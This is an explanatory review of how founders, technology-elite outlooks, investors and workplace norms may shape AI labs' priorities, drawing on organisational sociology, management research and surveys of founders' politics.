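# What shapes the priorities of AI labs: founders, careers and organisational culture

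## AI labs, their priorities, and how their people are studied

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains leading general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a lab finishes training a new model, its managers have to decide whether to release it at once or test it further. An early release brings in revenue and users, and perhaps a lead over rivals. Longer testing gives engineers time to find dangerous behaviour before the public does, but it uses staff and chips that could serve customers or train the next model. Almost everyone at a lab would say they want both safety and speed, so such statements are little help in identifying its priorities. A lab's priorities are what it gives money, computing power, staff and management attention to when its aims conflict.

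In 2026, after a security incident involving one of its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved engineers to securing its systems, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The pause is better evidence of a priority than a mission statement, because OpenAI set aside product work to improve security. However, the figure comes from the company's own president, and the pause was a temporary response to an embarrassing event.

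AI labs' stated priorities are easier to find than evidence of how they act on them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Testing that claim would require a case in which Google had to choose between staying at the frontier and something else it wanted. Delays are hard to interpret in this way. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, but an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone whether managers wanted more safety testing or the model was not good enough yet.

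### The main labs

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Brockman, a co-founder, now oversees both its products and its computing infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began in January 2021, a month after its seven founders left OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). Two of the seven, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president.
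- Google DeepMind began in 2010 as the London start-up DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman, and he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.
- SpaceXAI began in 2023 as xAI, under Elon Musk, who still controls it. It took its present name in July 2026, five months after merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).
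- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has had an AI research lab since 2013 and put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work in 2025.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese company that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. It publishes its models for anyone to download.

Ownership varies across the six labs. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are part of larger, publicly traded companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing.

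### Five explanations

One explanation for AI labs' priorities is the influence of their founders, whose early choices about hiring, ownership and purpose may outlast the circumstances in which they made them. A broader explanation is that the technology elite, meaning the founders, executives and investors who control large technology companies or fortunes made in them, share an outlook and build their companies to match it. Other observers point to the AI safety movement, a network of researchers, donors and organisations who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and who may have given some labs their early staff, money and sense of purpose. Many economists would look instead at investors and competitors, and ask whether managers who must raise billions and keep up with rivals have much room to act on their beliefs. The last explanation is everyday working norms. Unwritten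 rules about which test result is good enough, or who may delay a launch, can settle a question of risk before any executive hears of it.

The five are hard to separate because the people in them choose one another. Founders choose their investors and staff, and staff choose which founders to work for. In Anthropic's share sale, for example, the proposed structure would give the seven co-founders together 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect most of the board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors could read those terms before buying. If Anthropic one day accepts an expensive delay and its shareholders do not protest, the reason might be the founders' votes or the kind of investor who was willing to buy on those terms.

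Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August 2026 raises the same difficulty. Dean, the company's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a firm that aims to automate research. According to Nolan, he told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that do not serve the purest financial interest. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is nonetheless a founding investor. If Discovery Loop proves willing to wait for profit, it would be hard to tell whether to credit Dean, the firm's legal form or its backers, since the founders helped choose both the legal form and the backers.

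### Methods, and what each can show

Surveys of founders are the best way to compare firms. A sociologist can ask two hundred founders the same questions about how they hire and supervise people, then return years later to see which firms grew and which closed. But a founder who claims to hire for commitment may be describing an ideal, or a memory coloured by later success. Six AI labs are also too small a sample for a survey, so the findings come mostly from start-ups in general and apply to AI labs only by analogy.

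Public texts are far easier to collect. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) analysed the tweets and charitable statements of the richest people in technology in *A class for itself?*, but acknowledged that publicity staff might have written some of the tweets. Such texts are good evidence of how people want to appear, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

Legal documents are a partial exception. A company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, such as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and securities law penalises false statements in it. Its facts about ownership and spending therefore deserve more trust than a tweet does. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, read the company's October filing as an effort to sound "as much as possible like a normal company",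 with only a brief mention of the danger to humanity's survival. He was writing as a critic, and other readers may read it differently. A scholar who counted words in that filing to measure how much Anthropic's leaders worry about catastrophe would partly be measuring what their lawyers and bankers thought investors should read.

Employment records from online professional profiles partly avoid the problem of self-presentation, because a job history is harder to embellish than an account of one's beliefs. They let researchers follow millions of people from employer to employer without interviewing anyone. But they don't show why people move. A move from Google to Anthropic looks the same whether the engineer went for the mission, the salary or a friend. Coverage is also incomplete. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues,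 2026) includes only publicly traded firms in its network and ends in 2022, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were still private.

Interviews can uncover the reasons behind a lab's decisions, since a good interviewer can press past the official answer about why a team stopped a launch. But the people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse, and keeping them anonymous can remove useful detail. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers, interviewed 25, and replaced the names of employers with broad categories, so a reader cannot use the results to compare one lab with another.

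Ethnography, in which a researcher spends months inside a workplace watching what people do, gives the closest view of everyday norms. An ethnographer might see what happens when a safety test fails just before a launch, including things that nobody present would think to mention in an interview. However, the method covers only one site at a time, and managers decide which meetings the researcher may attend.

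Memoirs, leaks and court records reveal decisions that none of the other methods do. The turnover of executives at OpenAI in August 2026 is an example. Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reports that Brockman told CNBC the company's departures looked unusual only because it received so much attention. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes a private call that month in which Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending. No survey or press release would have revealed that call. But somebody had to tell a reporter about it, and people who disclose private calls usually have an interest in how the story comes out.

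Memoirists have a similar slant, and they also write years later, knowing how things ended. Court cases are unusually valuable because they can force companies to hand over emails and executives to testify under oath, but each side's lawyers select the documents that help their client. An opening complaint is weaker evidence still, because it is one party's account and no court has yet weighed the evidence. For example, Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards.

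Access is the largest practical obstacle. Very rich and powerful people seldom grant interviews to academics because they have little to gain from them. Brockmann and colleagues approached all 100 people on their list and obtained one face-to-face interview. Less senior lab staff sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover unreleased models and internal plans, the same matters over which a lab's aims conflict. The people freest to speak tend to be those who have left, often after a disagreement, or those the company has chosen to speak for it. Most public knowledge of particular decisions inside the labs therefore comes from journalists and former employees.

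Outside auditors may soon see more of AI labs than scholars have. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed under an accord with the US administration to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But an auditor checks whether controls exist and work, which is different from asking why managers wanted them.

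### From evidence to causes

Even with perfect access to a lab, a researcher would have to distinguish between several explanations for its scientists' beliefs. Suppose that 80 per cent of them expect AI to take over most research within five years, compared with 40 per cent of similar university scientists. The gap could come from selection, if people with certain beliefs choose the lab or its recruiters choose them. It could also come from socialisation, if working there changes people's beliefs. Or sceptics might join in equal numbers and then quit, which is selection at the exit. A single survey could not distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same figures. Someone would have to question the same people before they joined, some years afterwards, and again if they left. If selection is the main cause, a lab that wants more internal dissent has to recruit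 differently, but that would not help for long if the main cause is socialisation, because new recruits would soon think like everyone else.

Confounding arises when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two move together even though neither causes the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge possible confounding in their own data, because good business prospects may attract both skilled workers and investors. Among the labs, the founding date is an obvious confounder. DeepMind was founded in 2010, when there was no general-purpose AI product to sell and long-term research was the natural choice. Anthropic was founded in 2021, after work by some of its founders had helped to show that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Any comparison of the two groups of founders' characters is therefore also a comparison of the conditions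 in which they started.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Every lab on the list above was still training important models in late 2026. The list omits Inflection AI, which a DeepMind co-founder helped start in 2022, because most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. If all the surviving labs had bold founders, boldness would seem to explain their success, even if the failed labs had equally bold founders. The bias also affects studies of individuals, since interviews with current staff leave out everyone who left because they found the place intolerable, while memoirs come disproportionately from those people.

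The small number of labs is another problem. Five explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six labs can display at most six of them. Coincidences are also likely with so few labs. Suppose three labs release models quickly and three slowly. A trait that three of the six have purely by chance will belong to exactly the three fast labs one time in twenty, and a researcher who tries five unrelated traits like this has about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

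The six labs are also not fully separate cases. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. Senior researchers move between the labs. In 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic, as Nolan notes. Some labs share equipment, since SpaceX sells computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). So when two labs adopt the same practice, they may have reached it independently, or one may have learned it from the other.

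Comparing a lab with its own past avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's founders stayed in place when the company went public, so a later change in its priorities would more likely come from its new owners, or from something else that happened around the same time, than from a change of leaders. Google DeepMind is the opposite case, with a new head under the same parent company. But Kavukcuoglu took over when the flagship model was late and prominent researchers were leaving, and either could have changed the lab's priorities whoever was in charge.

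## The case that founders set a lasting course

Many companies keep working the way their founders chose, even after the founders have left and the market has changed. Sociologists call this imprinting, meaning that the conditions and choices at an organisation's founding have a lasting effect on it. If imprinting is strong, much of what an AI lab does today results from decisions a few people made when it had no product and hardly any staff.

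The idea comes from the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who set it out in *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted in 2000). He noticed that organisations of one type tend to appear in waves, and that they often keep the form they had when their wave began. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, American industries that had formed before the factory age still relied on family labour far more than later industries did. He suggested that an old form might last because it still works well, because people inside the organisation have an interest in keeping it, or because competition is too weak to displace it.

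Stinchcombe's argument depends little on the founder's personality. By "social structure" he meant the stable features of the society outside the organisation, such as laws, institutions and population. Two founders with the same character would build different firms in 1850 and 1950, because the available workers, money and machines would differ. So a lasting imprint is not in itself evidence that the founder's beliefs mattered.

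Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research that followed in *Imprinting* (2013) and defined the term more strictly. An organisation must take on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and it must keep them after the surroundings have changed a good deal. The last condition excludes many apparent cases. It makes sense for a start-up with no money to be frugal, but if it is still frugal ten years later, with billions in the bank, imprinting is a plausible explanation.

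### How an imprint forms

A founder might hire ten researchers because their published work is impressive. Those ten then interview the next fifty candidates and prefer people whose work they admire. The way the firm handles its first emergencies also tends to become routine. If the ten once decided on a product launch by arguing until everybody agreed, the hundredth employee will find a weekly meeting for that purpose and assume all firms have one. Promotions go to people who did well by the standards of the early years, and they judge the next group by the same standards. By then the founder may no longer interview candidates, and most of the staff may never have discussed the firm's purpose with the person who chose it.

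The parts also support one another, which makes any one of them hard to change. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, gave the example of a start-up that spends heavily on training. It gains more than other firms from choosing recruits carefully and keeping them, because it loses the training it paid for when an employee leaves. Hiring less carefully to save money would then reduce the return on training. Employees also find it easier to learn what a firm expects of them when its rules on pay, hiring and supervision follow the same principle.

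### The Stanford start-ups

The same researchers produced the best-known evidence on imprinting in technology firms. In 1994 they began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied Silicon Valley firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. Most worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology. The team found 676 suitable firms, approached 250 and persuaded 100 to take part. They later recruited more, bringing the total to 186, and followed the firms through public records until June 2001.

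Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". About two-thirds of the first hundred could describe one. Others rejected the idea, and one said that models were a cause of failure in start-ups. The answers differed on why employees would stay, whom to hire, and how to coordinate and control the work. One founder summed up his model as "you work, you get paid". Another wanted the company to feel like a family and recalled Bill Hewlett, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, cooking hamburgers at the company picnic.

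Three options for attachment, three for hiring and four for control allowed 36 combinations, but more than half of the founders held one of just five. The table lists these five blueprints and the number of founders who held each, from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

| Blueprint | Why people stay | Whom to hire | How to control work | Founders |
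|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task | Peers and shared culture | 49 |
| Commitment | Emotional attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Peers and shared culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
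| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for the task | Direct supervision | 5 |

The remaining 70 founders had some other combination.

The researchers measured change by comparing the founder's blueprint with that of the chief executive at the time of the interview, then tracked what happened to the firm. Firms whose blueprint had changed failed at about three times the rate of those whose blueprint had not. Replacing the founder with an outsider made no appreciable difference to the failure rate if the blueprint stayed the same. So the founder's way of organising people seems to have mattered more to survival than the founder's continued presence. The threefold estimate is rough, though, because only 28 of the 154 firms in this part of the study failed. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times.

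Changing the blueprint had no significant effect on a firm's chance of going public, but it did seem to affect growth in market value afterwards. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive grew about 5 per cent more slowly per month. Over three years, that gap compounds to a nearly sixfold difference. This is a very large effect to infer from 42 firms, most of which were trading during the technology boom of the late 1990s and the crash that followed.

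The choice of blueprint seemed to matter too. Firms that began with the commitment blueprint went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms, and none of them failed. After going public, star firms grew fastest, by about 6 per cent a month more than engineering firms, and autocracies grew slowest. But only eleven firms began with the commitment blueprint. If the blueprint made no difference and each firm had the average 18 per cent chance of failing, all eleven would survive about one time in nine.

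Hannan and colleagues attributed the damage from changing a firm's blueprint to broken trust. People who joined a firm on one understanding of how it would treat them resent the switch to another, and some leave. Financial trouble could also produce this pattern. In an account of the research for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) reported that some firms moved to tighter control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Such a firm might fail because it ran out of money, whether or not it changed its blueprint. The researchers allowed for revenue, industry and venture capital backing, and found no other significant cause of blueprint change. However, they had no revenue figures for about a third of the monthly records and treated those firms as having no revenue, so they could easily have missed a firm's financial trouble.

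The blueprints also rest on founders' memories, which later success may have coloured. However, the founder's recalled blueprint predicted how much administration a firm had by the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If people had been adjusting their stories to fit the present, the current chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor. This result is probably the project's most direct evidence of imprinting, because it connects an early idea to a later structure without relying on the firm's success or failure.

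The threefold failure rate is weaker evidence that founders set a *lasting* course. It shows that departing from the founder's blueprint was risky, but the researchers found that nearly half the firms (75 of 156) had done so, though none was more than ten years old when the study recruited them. An AI lab could likewise abandon its founding approach, even if doing so made it more likely to fail.

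The sample of 1990s Silicon Valley firms also suffers from survivorship bias, because the researchers could recruit only firms that had already grown to ten employees. All the firms were in one region with an extremely tight labour market, where an unhappy engineer could find another job within days. Staff might have put up with a change of blueprint in a place with fewer employers. Most importantly, a blueprint describes how a firm treats its employees. The project's interviews would not have distinguished between two founders who both ran commitment firms but disagreed completely about whether to release a dangerous product.

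### Do the people at the top matter?

Upper echelons theory deals more directly with the beliefs of the people in charge. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, argued that the background of top managers partly predicts a firm's strategy and performance. No executive can take in everything about a complicated situation, so experience and values affect which facts executives notice, how they interpret them, and therefore what seems the obvious thing to do. An engineer and a lawyer who read the same report on a failed safety test may worry about different things. Few executives will take a psychological test, so researchers usually rely on observable traits such as age, education and career.

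An imprint should outlast the founder, whereas upper echelons theory implies that priorities shift when someone with a different background takes over. In *Upper echelons theory* (2007), an update of the original article, Hambrick made managerial discretion one of the theory's conditions, because an executive's values hardly matter if rivals, regulators or lenders leave only one workable option.

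To find out whether the person matters, one can follow managers from firm to firm. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, did this with data on large American companies from 1969 to 1999. They found slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, and about 600 firms that had employed them. Their model was

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda + \varepsilon_{it}$$

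where $y_{it}$ is a decision by firm *i* in year *t*, such as its spending on research. The model first takes out whatever was common to all firms that year ($\alpha_t$), whatever was permanent about the firm ($\gamma_i$), and changing circumstances such as its size and cash flow ($X_{it}$). The term $\lambda$ is the part that goes with the manager, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained.

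Adding the managers improved the model for most decisions. The share of variation it explained, adjusted for the number of variables, rose from 25 to 36 per cent for the number of acquisitions, from 78 to 83 per cent for research spending, and from 72 to 77 per cent for the return on assets. A manager at the 75th percentile made nearly one more acquisition a year than a manager at the 25th, in a sample where the average firm made fewer than one.

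Bertrand and Schoar found that managers who oversaw unusually high research spending at one firm tended to do so at the next. To check the timing, they repeated the analysis as if each manager had arrived three years earlier. The connection nearly disappeared, which suggests that the firms had mostly not begun to change before the new manager came. They did not claim to have measured a causal effect, because boards do not hire at random. A board that has decided to expand may look for somebody known for expansion and wait until that person arrives to begin. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) gives some support to the idea that fit matters, since its estimates attribute differences in productivity to mismatches between chief executives and firms rather than to one type of executive being better everywhere.

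A more serious problem emerged twenty years later, when Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial "style"* and generally found weaker effects. When they assigned managers' periods of employment at random, the random managers seemed to have about as much "style" as the real ones. The method therefore seems to detect style even where managers could have had no influence, which makes its findings about real managers much less credible.

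Even without this problem, the method would be of little use for founders. It separates a manager's effect from a firm's by using data on managers who move between firms. It cannot do this for a founder who has only ever run one company, and Bertrand and Schoar had to leave such people out of their estimates.

### How much is luck

A related dispute is over how much chief executives affect profits. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of what earlier researchers had credited to chief executives was chance. He used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication. In an invented example, profits are pure luck, each year is independent of the last, and every firm has four chief executives over twenty years, who serve five years each. Some will happen to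 get better years than others, so a simple statistical model will, on average, attribute about 15 per cent of all the variation in profits to chief executives who had no influence. With two chief executives who serve ten years each, the figure falls to 5 per cent, because good and bad years have more time to even out.

Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*. They repeated Fitza's calculations and argued that his method greatly overstated the role of luck. They preferred multilevel modelling, which moves extreme estimates based on only a few years towards the average, and with it they found an effect well above chance. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that even with the better method, the result did not hold under more realistic assumptions about how luck works. Good luck can last, for instance.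 A firm that happens to own the right patent may have five good years in a row, which will make its chief executive look talented.

Later work has tended to support a real effect but has not settled its size. According to the entry *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Keller and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study with a much larger sample and generally confirmed a high chief-executive effect. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the effect had grown over sixty years of American data. Fitza's objection still applies, because lasting luck could affect these results too.

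But profit is an odd measure of priorities, because it also depends on customers and competitors. A chief executive may have complete control over how much a firm spends on safety research and still have little effect on its profits. So even if Fitza is right about performance, founders could still decide what their companies try to do.

### Founders and risk

Two studies from 2017 looked at attitudes more closely related to a firm's willingness to take risks. *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?*, by Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen, compared founder and professional chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in conference calls with investors, and they were more likely to issue profit forecasts that proved too high. They also tended to keep share options that a more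 cautious person would have cashed in, which suggests that they thought their companies were undervalued.

The forecasts and options are better evidence than the tweets, because a cheerful tweet risks nothing, while someone who keeps an option too long can lose a great deal of money. Yet the founders' companies in the sample had grown into some of the largest in America, and a person who has been right against the odds once may reasonably expect to be right again. The study can therefore show that successful founders are more confident than hired managers, but not whether they were already confident when they founded their companies or became so after succeeding.

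Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and P. Raghavendra Rau avoided part of that difficulty by studying chief executives' childhoods. For *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, they looked up deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms and other natural disasters in the American county where each chief executive was born, when the executive was between five and fifteen. An executive's later career can't have caused those disasters, so the direction of cause is clearer than with tweets.

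The researchers found that chief executives from counties with a moderate number of deaths ran firms with more debt, less cash in reserve and more acquisitions than those who had seen no fatal disaster, while those from the worst-hit counties were more cautious. Their explanation is that people who live through a disaster without seeing its worst consequences learn that danger is survivable, and people who see the worst learn to fear it. This seems plausible, but a theory in which the same kind of experience can make people either more or less cautious is easier to fit to data than one that predicts a single direction. The results are also averages over many chief executives, so they don't justify explaining one founder's decisions by a childhood event, as biographers often do.

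### Founders who leave to start a rival

A founder's earlier career is easier to document than their childhood, and many founders once worked for another firm in the same industry. Anthropic, for example, is a spin-off whose founders came from OpenAI. Research on spin-offs suggests that founders commonly learn from other companies, as did the founder who admired Bill Hewlett's hamburgers.

In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), the sociologist Damon Phillips traced Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and recorded which firms their founders had come from. He argued that departing lawyers take with them clients, contacts, and a working knowledge of how to run a practice. This transfer improved the new firm's chances of survival and reduced those of the firm they had left.

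Phillips's *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005) used the same law firms to examine whether new firms also copied their parents' habits, which survival rates alone cannot show. Founders who came from firms where women held senior positions were more likely to promote women in their own. Promotion decisions are closer to priorities than survival is, because they reflect whom the firm values. Law firms are a favourable case for inheritance, however, because they need little equipment and consist mostly of their people and the way they work.

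*Imprinting through inheritance* separates the influence of a company's parent firm from that of the period in which the company starts. Conditions at founding strongly affected how enterprising the first generation of firms was, but had no such effect on later generations, each of which resembled the one before it. If this holds more widely, Stinchcombe's emphasis on the conditions of the time is right for the first firms in a field, and later founders carry forward some of the influence of those conditions through habits they learned at work.

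Inheritance does not explain why people quit a good job to compete with their old employer. Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson proposed an explanation in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2010). In their theory, the people who run a firm form opinions about the best strategy from different and imperfect information. Sometimes these opinions diverge, and a senior employee becomes convinced that the firm is making a mistake but lacks the power to correct it. The employee leaves when the expected gain from following the other strategy exceeds the cost of starting a company. This can happen among honest people with different information, without anyone being greedy, reckless or unusually principled.

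Klepper and Thompson checked the theory against patterns already found in industries such as cars and lasers. Successful firms produce more spin-offs than weak ones, and their spin-offs do better. Departures also become more common after a change of control, when new owners or managers are likely to disagree with existing staff. The theory can explain these patterns, but so can other explanations. Successful firms also teach their employees more and make them richer, and either would help an employee start a company even without a disagreement. Founders' own accounts do not settle the question, because founders may prefer to cite a disagreement over strategy rather than a wish to own more of the shares.

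Phillips's account and Klepper and Thompson's may both be true of the same firm. People who leave over one decision still know only the methods they have practised, and they are unlikely to redesign the hiring interview or the weekly meeting when their quarrel was about something else. A spin-off would therefore probably resemble its parent in most of its daily work but differ sharply on the matter that made its founders leave.

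## The case that technology elites share an outlook

Many critics of Silicon Valley argue that its whole elite holds much the same view of technology, markets and government. A founder who leaves a company over one disagreement may still agree with its managers about most other things. If the critics are right, it matters less who founded a particular AI lab, because almost anyone with the money and contacts to start one would have similar priorities.

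### From the commune to the computer

The classic statement of this view is *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by the English media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They argued that a loose alliance of West Coast writers, hackers, artists and businesspeople had merged the hippies' dislike of authority and large organisations with the free-market politics of the New Right, although the two outlooks had been opposed in the 1960s. Technological determinism, the belief that new technology changes society in a direction of its own, reconciled them. People who believed in it expected computer networks to bring about both a community without bosses and a market without regulators, so they did not have to choose between the two.

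Barbrook and Cameron also thought the mixture suited skilled technology workers, who were well paid and set their own hours but had no guarantee of another contract. But they considered it false as history. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the US Defense Department's request, and the internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years.

Their evidence for the ideology itself was thin. They quoted magazines, above all *Wired*, and a few well-known authors, but did not try to find out how many people in the industry agreed. People who write manifestos are unlikely to be typical of those who run companies.

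The historian Fred Turner gave a fuller account of how the ideas spread in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they saw the computer as a symbol of bureaucracy and war. By the 1990s, many people saw it as a tool of personal freedom. Turner traced much of the change to Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for people setting up communes. Brand listed calculators alongside deerskin jackets and printed letters from technology researchers next to reports from rural hippies. In 1985 he brought the two groups together again on the WELL, an early online discussion system, and members of his network later helped to create *Wired*.

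In Turner's account, the counterculture's commune-builders had turned away from political protest early on and expected better tools and changed minds to improve society. So they disagreed surprisingly little with the Republicans of the 1990s, who wanted government to leave the technology industry alone. Turner therefore rejected the common story that business took over the counterculture and discarded its ideals.

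Turner's explanation is easier to check than Barbrook and Cameron's because he followed particular people and publications. But it mainly concerns how a small network shaped the language used to describe computing in public, and others in the industry described it differently. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* cites the researcher Becca Lewis on George Gilder, an investment guru who became known for attacking feminism and later praised high technology as the purest form of enterprise. Gilder arrived at a similar enthusiasm for entrepreneurs without the influence of the counterculture.

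### A survey of founders

A survey can show how common such views are. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra conducted one for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16 per cent, and kept the 603 from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. They put the same questions to 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public.

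The founders were well to the left on most subjects. About 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 per cent Donald Trump. Some 83 per cent favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. Only 24 per cent liked the idea of a government that provided only defence and policing, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats in the general public. These answers don't fit the free-market half of the Californian Ideology.

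The founders' answers on regulation fit it much better. Some 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to lose influence, a view that only 18 per cent of Democratic donors held. Broockman and his colleagues then asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each combination.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
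|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18 | 60 | 3 | 19 |
| Democratic donors | 63 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Republican donors | 3 | 21 | 2 | 75 |
| Democrats in the public | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Republicans in the public | 29 | 35 | 9 | 27 |
| Millionaires in the public | 32 | 30 | 9 | 29 |

No other group in the table had a majority for redistribution without tight regulation. The comparison with other millionaires is rough because the public sample included only about 70 of them, but a gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance.

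To test whether founders oppose regulation simply because it costs them money, the researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent approved of Uber's practice and 96 per cent approved of the florists'. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair. Technology founders have nothing to gain from higher flower prices, so their approval looks like a real belief about markets.

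A second experiment gave less clear results. The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good, and varied the industry in the question. Founders averaged 2.61 for business in general and 2.89 for technology. Ordinary Democrats and Democratic donors also became more hostile to regulation when the question named technology, so the researchers concluded that self-interest did not explain the founders' reaction. But the same results imply that founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulation of finance, averaging 2.11 compared with 2.38. Founders were much more hostile to regulation than Democratic donors were, whatever the industry.

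Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford undergraduates, who did not yet have companies to protect. Among computer science students, 57 per cent chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 per cent of biology students. This suggests that part of the outlook forms before people start their careers, although computer science students can already guess which industry will employ them. On labour unions, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, so founders may come to dislike unions later, perhaps as employers.

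In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein argued that the whole pattern arises because founders are extreme optimists who care more about raising living standards than about reducing inequality. He reported that 80 per cent would put economic growth ahead of equality if the two conflicted. Someone with these views could happily pay taxes to help the poor but resent any rule that slowed a new product. If AI lab leaders think the same way, they might support generous payments to people who lose their jobs to AI but resist a law that delayed the next model. However, the researchers did not ask about AI safety, and the typical founder in their sample ran a company of about a hundred people.

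### The elections since the survey

By 2024 some of the richest people in technology had switched their support to Donald Trump. A Washington Post study of the 100 wealthiest Americans, quoted in FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025), linked the switch to anger at the Biden administration's policing of the industry and to Trump's promise to limit AI regulation. Technology billionaires gave $394.1 million to the two presidential campaigns, according to a Guardian analysis described in Omer Kabir's *How much did Silicon Valley billionaires donate to Trump and Harris*. Trump's side received more than twice the $120 million that went to Kamala Harris.

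But Elon Musk gave nearly a quarter of a billion dollars of that money. Without him, technology billionaires gave several times as much to Harris as to Trump. The movement also extended beyond technology. A hundred billionaire families from all industries gave $2.6 billion in the 2024 elections and heavily favoured Republicans, according to an analysis by Americans for Tax Fairness cited in The Week's *Democrats vs. Republicans*.

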